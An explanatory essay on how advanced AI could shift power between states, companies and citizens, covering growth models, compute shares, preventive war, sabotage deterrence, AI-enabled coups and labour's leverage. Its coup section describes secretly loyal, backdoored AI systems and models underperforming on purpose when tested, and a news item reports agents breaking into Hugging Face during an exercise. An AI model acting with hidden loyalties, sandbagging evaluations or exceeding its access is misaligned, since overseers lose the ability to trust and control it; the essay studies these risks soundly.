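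Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to make better robots in existing German factories. American AI companies would compete for this business, and if they competed hard enough, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

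To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. It would also have to spread the technology quickly at home, which Ding considers the main source of national advantage. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, or that Americans would want to impoverish other democracies. He thinks a small group might do it after seizing power in a coup, and that a bloc of democracies might do it to authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same to democracies.

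A bloc that outgrew everyone else might set a dangerous precedent for itself. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second reply is fairly convincing, but it only helps if a single country outgrows the rest.

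Another of Davidson's arguments concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, which would leave its share unchanged. It could get more by arriving first if the first to arrive can take nearly everything, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

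Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produced 90% of world output only because it had better technology. Other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits, but if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it could keep its position.

Davidson ends up unsure whether diffusion would stop the United States, or a bloc it led, from producing more than 90% of world output. He deliberately does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

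### When an early lead lasts

Diffusion is also central to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Tobias Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that reinforces itself until, barring a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. His mathematical model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

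The simplest version assumes that hardware is plentiful and investment is quick. Let *Q* be the gap in quality and *D* the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each side uses its AI. In slightly simplified notation, once the initial head start has faded,

change in Q = βD − aQ

change in D = ρQ − bD

The follower closes the gap in quality at rate *a* and the gap in deployment at rate *b*. If *a* is 0.14 and nothing else happens, half of the gap in quality disappears in about five years. The other two numbers work in the leader's favour. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, at a rate β, and better AI is worth using more widely, at a rate ρ. When *a* and *b* are both positive, the gaps grow without limit if

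β × ρ > a × b

In one of Sytsma's examples, the follower tends to catch up quickly, with *a* and *b* both at 0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The leader pulls away because βρ is 0.81, which is greater than *ab* at 0.04. In another example, AI progress has stalled, with *a* and *b* at 0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. The two converge because βρ is 0.005, which is less than *ab* at 0.0625. If better AI directly speeds up further improvement in AI, *a* can become negative, and then the leader pulls away however weak the other feedback is.

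Sytsma also considers scarce hardware and slow investment. Scarce hardware protects the follower at first by limiting how widely the leader can use its AI. But a richer leader can buy more chips, use its AI more, learn more and become richer still, while the follower remains short of chips. Slow investment gives the follower time, but if hardware is plentiful, it only delays their divergence.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two sides converged in about 21% of the simulations. In about 51% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

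A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With quick investment, the leader reached a hundredfold advantage in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and in 62% with a two-year head start. The proportion that converged hardly changed. This is because, in the model, the strength of the feedback determines whether gaps shrink or grow, and the head start mostly determines their initial size.

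These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for how strongly better AI directly affects its own rate of improvement, so they are not the probability that one country will dominate. Sytsma drew this number evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and it was positive, meaning that better AI sped up its own improvement, in about five-eighths of all simulations, or roughly 2,500. The leader gained a hundredfold advantage in 1,942 of these, almost four in five, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about one in eighteen. Simulations with positive feedback therefore made up 96% of those with a hundredfold gap.

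The results therefore depend mostly on whether AI accelerates its own development, and the range Sytsma chose determined how often it did. He based the upper end on estimates that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast. He then assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. Halving either fraction would halve the upper end of the range.

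Sytsma presents the results as patterns, not forecasts. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. It also assumes that the follower's rate of catching up stays the same however far behind it is. Sytsma notes that if a wider gap gave the follower more to copy and a stronger reason to catch up, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

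The simulations are more useful for what they suggest about timing. When AI sped up its own improvement, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold advantage, and it took longer when the advantage came from reinvested income. A follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. It could often delay or prevent divergence driven by reinvested income, but it could do little about divergence driven by AI improving itself once that had begun.

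### How quickly rivals catch up now

Researchers can measure how long it takes others to match the best existing models. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once an open-weight model matches an older closed one, any government or company with enough hardware to run it has roughly the capability that only the leader had before.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models in the world. Its researchers combined many tests into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. When they instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag was six months.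 An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months.

These figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their strongest models, so outsiders can't compare them.

The lag may be longer for some abilities than for others. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from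 almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run, at roughly $46 per attempt on the simulated network versus $85 for the older closed model. But AISI warned that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on a different cyber index.

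The lead among closed models has not stayed with one company either. In Epoch AI's scores, first place changed hands four times in seven months. OpenAI took it with GPT-5 in August 2025, Google passed OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December, Google retook it on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI did so again on 5 March. The differences in score were often smaller than the uncertainty in them, so for much of this time arguably no company had a clear lead.

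How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast output is growing. If a country's output doubles every 30 years, a four-month lead puts it less than 1% ahead of a rival on the same path. If output doubles every year, the leader produces 26% more than the rival, and if it doubles every month, 16 times as much. The present lags are good evidence against a decisive advantage now, but they would not rule one out if growth became as fast as Davidson thinks possible.

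### Chips are harder to copy than models

China trails the United States by much more in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes China's total hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total.

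China is also far from closing this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. If Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips, its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI estimates it would reach only about 11% even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China could make that year.

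Seven times as much computing power has therefore not given the United States a lead of more than a few months in the models that rivals can compare. This is partly because developers everywhere learn from published research and each other's products. Companies also use computing power for many things besides building better models. Epoch AI thinks that most computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

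But a country needs chips to use a model as well as to train it. If two countries have the same model and one has seven times as many chips, it can run about seven times as many copies to write software, search for flaws in a rival's networks or design weapons. In Sytsma's terms, the gap in quality is small but the gap in hardware is large, so comparing each country's best model could make the two look almost equal even though one can do several times as much work.

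### Companies as powers

Private companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the best-known models but rent nearly all of the computing power they use. Epoch AI lists Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers, although Google builds competing models. If Google stopped renting chips to Anthropic, it would lose a large customer but also weaken a rival, so Anthropic's position depends partly on its contracts and partly on having other suppliers.

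No AI developer is close to a monopoly on computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, in the equivalent of H100 chips:

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
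| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI probably had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, and it may not have had the most. These positions can also change fast. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

Davidson nevertheless thinks a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though this is unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, and keep it by buying up most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging its rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour, but it would still need factories and machines.

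The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not simply buy more than half of it. It would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, after nine months it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This would be more than everyone else had, but the company would have to reach that point before a rival matched its AI. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years. In a later note, Forethought calls the scenario more plausible than this suggests, because a company might first use AI to improve its software very rapidly before it starts building.

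A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers could refuse every sale that would help others catch up, whereas a government would have to impose that policy on many competing firms. But the company would still be in some country and need its land, electricity and courts. That country's government would have strong reasons to stop the company as it acquired industry that it could turn to military use.

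A company can gain power over a government without outgrowing the world if officials depend on its AI. It can then threaten to withdraw the AI or set conditions on its use. As with soldiers and their king, there is a limit to what the company can demand, because the government will refuse if it would be better off doing without the AI, replacing it or forcing the company to provide it. At present, replacing it is fairly easy, because several companies have similar models and a government that switched might lose only a few months of progress. If one company had a monopoly, the government could not switch and would have to use force or give in.

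Governments have been able to use force against very powerful companies in the past. The East India Company came to rule much of India, with an army of more than 200,000 men, and governed far more people than lived in Britain. But it depended on a charter that Parliament could change. Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a government board in 1784, and in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India, the British state took over its territories and army.

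## Why rivals may act before the balance shifts

Parliament could take over the East India Company in 1858 because Britain was still much stronger than the Company. A government that expects a rival to outgrow it has a reason to act early, because its strength relative to the rival is greater now than it will be later.

### Promises that the rising side would break

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a deal is the commitment problem, in which one side can't be trusted to keep it. When power is shifting, nobody can rely on the rising state's promise not to use its future strength.

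In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains when a shift in power leads to war. The rising state is weaker for now, so to avoid war it has to promise its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting. Once it is stronger, it may want to break that promise, and it certainly will if the shift is large and rapid enough. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if neither state is especially aggressive or misinformed.

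In a simplified version with one period before the shift and one after it, the declining state fights if

p(V₁ + V₂) − c > V₁ + qV₂

Here V₁ is the value of what the two states are dividing before the shift, and V₂ is its value afterwards. The declining state's chance of winning a war is *p* now and *q* after the shift. The winner takes everything from then on, and *c* is the damage that fighting does to the declining state. The left side is what the declining state can expect from fighting now. The right side is the most the rising state can credibly offer, which is all of V₁, because it can hand that over at once, plus the part of V₂ that the declining state will still be strong enough to claim.

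Suppose V₁ is 20, V₂ is 80, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning now, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the declining state.

| Chance of winning after the shift | Most the rising state can credibly offer | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 + 40 = 60 | 50 | A bargain is possible |
| 20% | 20 + 16 = 36 | 50 | War |

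The rising state can keep the peace before the small shift by giving up a little more than half of the first 20, but before the large shift even giving up all 20 would not be enough. Yet both states would do better with a permanent 60:40 split of everything than with war, which leaves the declining state with 50 and the rising state with 30. That deal would be hard to keep, because it gives the rising state only 32 of the later 80, when it could by then demand 64.

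A more destructive war makes peace easier. If the declining state would lose 30 in the fighting, war would be worth only 30 to it overall, and it would accept the 36 instead. Nuclear weapons increase the losses far more than that.

Large and rapid economic shifts are also "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*. A country whose economy grows two percentage points faster than its rival's takes about 35 years to double its relative size, which leaves plenty of time to renegotiate. The commitment problem matters for AI mainly if AI can speed up its own development or economic growth as much as Davidson and Sytsma consider possible.

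### When the size or date is uncertain

Governments rarely know how large a shift will be. If the declining state in the example thinks the shift will be large with probability *x* and small otherwise, the best credible offer is worth 60 − 24*x*. The declining state will fight if *x* is above about 42%, sometimes over a shift that would have been small. The rising state can't easily offer reassurance, because it would claim that the shift will be small even if it expected a large one.

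A later shift makes a bargain easier, because the rising state has more to offer before it happens. If 40 of the 100 came before the large shift and 60 after it, the most the rising state could offer would be 40 + 12 = 52, just enough to prevent war for the moment. A declining state that knew the date could wait until shortly before the shift to see whether anything changed. Uncertainty about the date may lead it to strike years too early or miss its chance. American intelligence, for example, misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years.

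### Germany and Russia before 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Scholars argue most about the case of Germany in 1914.

Germany's war plan was to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia had finished mobilising. In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to add almost half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry its troops to the German border faster. Once the expansion and the railways were complete, the German plan might no longer work. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany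 could still win it.

The case of 1914 seems to fit, because Russia had no believable way to promise that it would not use the larger army it would have by 1917. But historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains the war. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to make their country a world power and used the crisis of July 1914 to start a war they had long considered. On his account, Russian growth affected the timing more than the aim. Gerhard Ritter replied that German leaders were mainly trying to save Austria-Hungary, their only dependable ally, and that a rigid military plan then turned a Balkan crisis into a general war. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across all the great powers.

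Other historians, including Karl Dietrich Erdmann, think the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a calculated risk. He backed Austria against Serbia hoping that Russia would stay out, and he accepted the danger of war partly because it seemed better to fight Russia in 1914 than in 1917. The most defensible use of the theory is probably to say that the expected shift made German leaders more willing to accept a war, but was not the only cause of it.

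The theory also has to explain why Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. One reasonable answer is that few people then expected Russia to recover so quickly. If so, the danger of war came from German forecasts as much as from Russian military strength. Germany had also helped cause the shift it feared, since its large army increase in 1913 encouraged France and Russia to expand their armies.

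### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the same fear to shape competition over AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

In one scenario, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The state that owned the system might then find a way to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down any missiles they fired back. Their nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it from going to war.

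A rival would have reason to stop such a project whether or not it expected the project to succeed. If the developers lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, they might dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI is disappointing.
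3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling of a data centre or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states can disable each other's AI projects, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that this standoff already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage and very hard to protect. Putting a data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. A state that expected its rivals to disable its project would have little reason to race for a monopoly.

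Sabotage can be more attractive than war because it prevents the shift. In the earlier example, suppose the declining state loses 5 by carrying out sabotage but keeps its 60% chance of winning. If the two states then divide everything 60:40, the declining state ends up with 55, compared with 50 from war. The rising state gets 40 minus the value of the ruined project, which may still be more than the 30 it would get from war.

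*Progress may be hard to see.* *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that such a standoff may be the default, but argues that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a better training method may be known only to a few researchers, who can use it in an existing data centre. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports a warning from Xue Lan of Tsinghua University that even leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A rival could therefore act too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

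Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres and argue that a huge government project to build superintelligence would be easy to spot by satellite. These methods would reveal the buildings but not what is running inside them, so the standoff would depend heavily on spies.

*Sabotage may not work.* *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea as precedents, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. AI may be harder to stop, because the owners of a trained model can keep copies in many places. If sabotage in the example had only a 50% chance of success, it would be worth 39 to the declining state, and war would again look better.

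Sabotage can help a rival even if it only delays a project. When rivals are months apart, a delay of a few months could erase a lead, although the saboteur might have to keep repeating the attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will make projects much better at detecting intruders. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. But the commitment problem would remain, because each side would have to trust the other to keep the agreement when breaking it might win a monopoly.

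An attack on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country, and it might escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as probably unnecessary, and it proposes that states explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce deaths and misunderstandings, but they can't make a threat believable if carrying it out might start a nuclear war. Covert sabotage is a much more believable threat, but it doesn't deter a rival whose engineers blame the failed training run on their own mistakes.

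### The United States and China

China and the United States, the two governments most likely to be in this position, held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

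The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could make accidents less dangerous. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.

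In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

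The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. In early December, Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong, "Development is paramount".

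Chips are also awkward to bargain with. Powell found that the commitment problem can arise when states negotiate over something that affects their future strength, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. If the United States sold China many more advanced chips in return for a promise, the chips would make it easier for China to break that promise later.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is currently close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He says this makes cooperation harder, but by Powell's reasoning it also makes a preventive attack less likely. An attack would become more likely if Chinese leaders came to believe that export controls, or AI systems that improve themselves, were about to put the United States too far ahead to catch.

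## What happens when rulers and owners need fewer people

A government that fears a rival's AI has good reason to automate its own army, offices and economy. It would then need fewer of its own people. AI that can do people's work makes them easier to replace and may make them easier to coerce, so soldiers, officials and workers could lose much of their leverage, though probably not all three groups at the same time.

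### What refusal has done

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers could vote to end it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names some of the people who obstructed him. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve flights over Seoul, refused the troops' helicopters three times because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait before the bridge to the Assembly's island. When a commander wanted to seize the election commission's servers, all seven members of his legal office objected. By 01:02, enough lawmakers had reached the building to demand an end to martial law.

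The soldiers who did arrive hesitated when citizens blocked them with their bare hands. According to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, these soldiers had grown up with films and novels about South Korea's earlier military rule. The Diplomat (2025) also credits lower-ranking soldiers with a crucial part in stopping Yoon. But some other units obeyed orders, and the disobedience worked partly because it gave a parliament that was ready to act the time to do so.

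Soldiers who refuse to fire can also help a coup. In March 1920 a paramilitary brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men marched on Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. The defence minister asked his senior commanders to defend the government buildings, and all but two refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The government fled and called a general strike. Up to 12 million people stopped work, Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, and most civil servants refused to cooperate with the new chancellor, Wolfgang Kapp. He held the government quarter but could not govern, and the coup collapsed after four days.

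Kapp's brigade got as far as it did because a coup needs few active supporters. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson explains this with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to shoot each other or end up on the losing side, so most will back whoever they expect the others to back. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have won, or they call the generals to a meeting and tell them everyone there has agreed. If nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest oppose it, as long as those opponents don't know how many others agree with them.

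### Coups with fewer accomplices

Soldiers carried out more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection and let a small group, or even one person, seize power with little or no human help. The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers.

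The report describes three risk factors.

Developers choose whom an AI system obeys, whereas a human soldier's allegiance has to be earned and kept. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under threat from a rival rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Asking for robots that obey the head of state sounds reasonable because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and Davidson thinks building them might be completely legal under current American law.

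Training the robots to obey only lawful orders is hard. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each say that the other is breaking the law, and a robot still has to do something. A general may also not want machines that decide for themselves which orders are legal, but machines that can't decide this can't refuse an order as Colonel Kim did.

Replacing many officers with copies of one system also removes the variety among them. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is

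0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Now suppose ten copies of one AI system replace the officers, and the system has a 90% chance of judging the order acceptable. Copies with the same information will mostly reach the same answer, so the chance that all ten accept is still close to 90%. Good training could make the copies much safer than the officers, however. If the system had only a 1% chance of accepting the order, each of ten independent officers would need about a 37% chance of refusing for the group to be equally safe. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions are never fully independent, but the example shows how much would depend on a few choices during training.

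*Hidden loyalty.* The head of an AI company could replace his staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to behave well until a particular signal appears and then pursue a different goal. In 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to slip it into a prominent model unnoticed. Methods for detecting it will improve too. The danger is greatest if one company is so far ahead that its auditors have only weaker AI to help them check its work.

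Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or weapons design. Executives and senior officials could demand unrestricted access for themselves, citing productivity or national security. A small group that alone had this access might hack an automated army or have robots secretly build a new one. It might also get better political advice than its opponents.

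The advice is the hardest of these advantages to assess. Forethought admits it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at political strategy, and a brilliant plan still needs someone with the authority to carry it out. Exclusive access also requires a large lead, and the leading companies' models have recently been months apart at most. But a few people inside one of those companies might gain a large lead over everyone outside the industry.

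Secretly loyal systems could also help a small group keep its exclusive access by performing badly on purpose when anyone else tests or uses them.

### Officials who stall

An elected leader can also take over a democracy from inside by filling the courts and legislature with supporters until nobody can check his power. Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest example and Hungary as a more recent, partial one. This kind of takeover needs no robot soldiers, so AI could help with it sooner.

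Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Suppose a tax office has enough inspectors to examine one return in a hundred. A leader who wants to harass his critics has to take inspectors off other work, and some may leak the list of names. With cheap AI, the office could examine every critic's return, find real mistakes in many of them and prosecute only the critics who made them. Each case might be lawful on its own. The AI would have replaced the inspectors who could have stalled or gone to a newspaper.

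Forethought recommends precautions that would partly replace human reluctance. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Armies would buy their AI systems from several independent suppliers, and nobody would command enough of these systems to stage a coup alone. A more tentative proposal is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising.

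A leader who is already seizing power could try to remove these rules. Forethought replies that the leader doesn't control some of them, such as the terms on which a company sells its AI. It also expects many potential usurpers to act only if they see an easy opportunity. Both replies are reasonable, but a president with emergency powers may be able to override a contract, so the rules probably need courts and legislators who can still enforce them.

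### Holding the country afterwards

A coup leader also has to rule a population that may hate him. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. Soldiers have families and neighbours, and they can't run ports and hospitals by themselves. Davidson thinks very powerful AI would make a ruler less dependent on the public's cooperation, because he could use it to replace people who refused to work with him.

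That depends on how much AI can replace. If a ruler had robot soldiers but still needed human engineers, clerks and doctors, he would be in much the same position as Kapp in 1920. He might find it easier than Kapp did to force people back to work, but forced workers do their jobs badly and have many chances for sabotage. Legitimacy would still save him a great deal of trouble, but it would matter much less once machines could also run the power stations and the tax office.

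Cheap drones might help people resist their rulers. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars and can destroy a tank worth millions. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-state groups within two decades. If so, rulers might still have to make concessions to avoid a revolt. But terrorists and criminals could get the same weapons, so this would be a dangerous way to protect democracy.

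Myanmar shows how such an advantage can shift. In October 2023 an alliance of rebel armies used cheap commercial drones to bomb army posts and captured many of them. The army then acquired large numbers of drones and jamming devices, many of them Chinese, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. A few drones can kill a general, but a long war takes thousands, along with batteries, repairs and constant changes to evade jamming. States can usually supply these more easily than rebels can.

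Drones also strengthen only one part of people's leverage, by making them harder to coerce. This helps workers whom the ruler still needs. If he can do without them, they gain nothing by refusing to work, however well armed they are. Their remaining leverage is the threat of damage, and the ruler may respond with better defences instead of concessions.

### When output triples and wages don't

Employers also need large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Anyone who needs that many people has to pay them and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable.

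Automation can weaken workers' position without making them poorer. Suppose AI triples a country's output from 100 to 300, while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers' total income would stay at 60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from property | 40 | 240 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 20% |

Total wages have not changed, so if prices have not changed either, workers as a group can buy as much as before. But their share of income has fallen to a third of what it was, while the owners' income has risen sixfold. Individual workers may also be earning more or less than before, since total wages would still be 60 if half the workers lost their jobs and the other half earned twice as much.

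The fall in workers' share of income matters wherever people compete for something in limited supply, such as land in a city or a politician's attention. Suppose workers and owners each spend 1% of their income on trying to influence a law, and each side's chance of success equals its share of the spending. The workers' chance falls from 60% to 20%, although they spend as much as before. The government's interests also change, because a smaller share of its revenue comes from wages. With a flat 30% tax on all income, wages supply 18 of its 30 units of revenue before the change and 18 of its 90 afterwards.

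Strikes would also be less effective. The general strike of 1920 stopped nearly everything because hardly any machine ran without people. If machines could produce most of the 240 by themselves, owners could wait much longer for strikers to give in.

Voters could prevent most of this. An extra 25% tax on the owners' 240 would raise 60, enough to double workers' income to 120. The owners would keep 180, still four and a half times what they started with. So everyone could be better off, provided people kept enough political power to insist on it.

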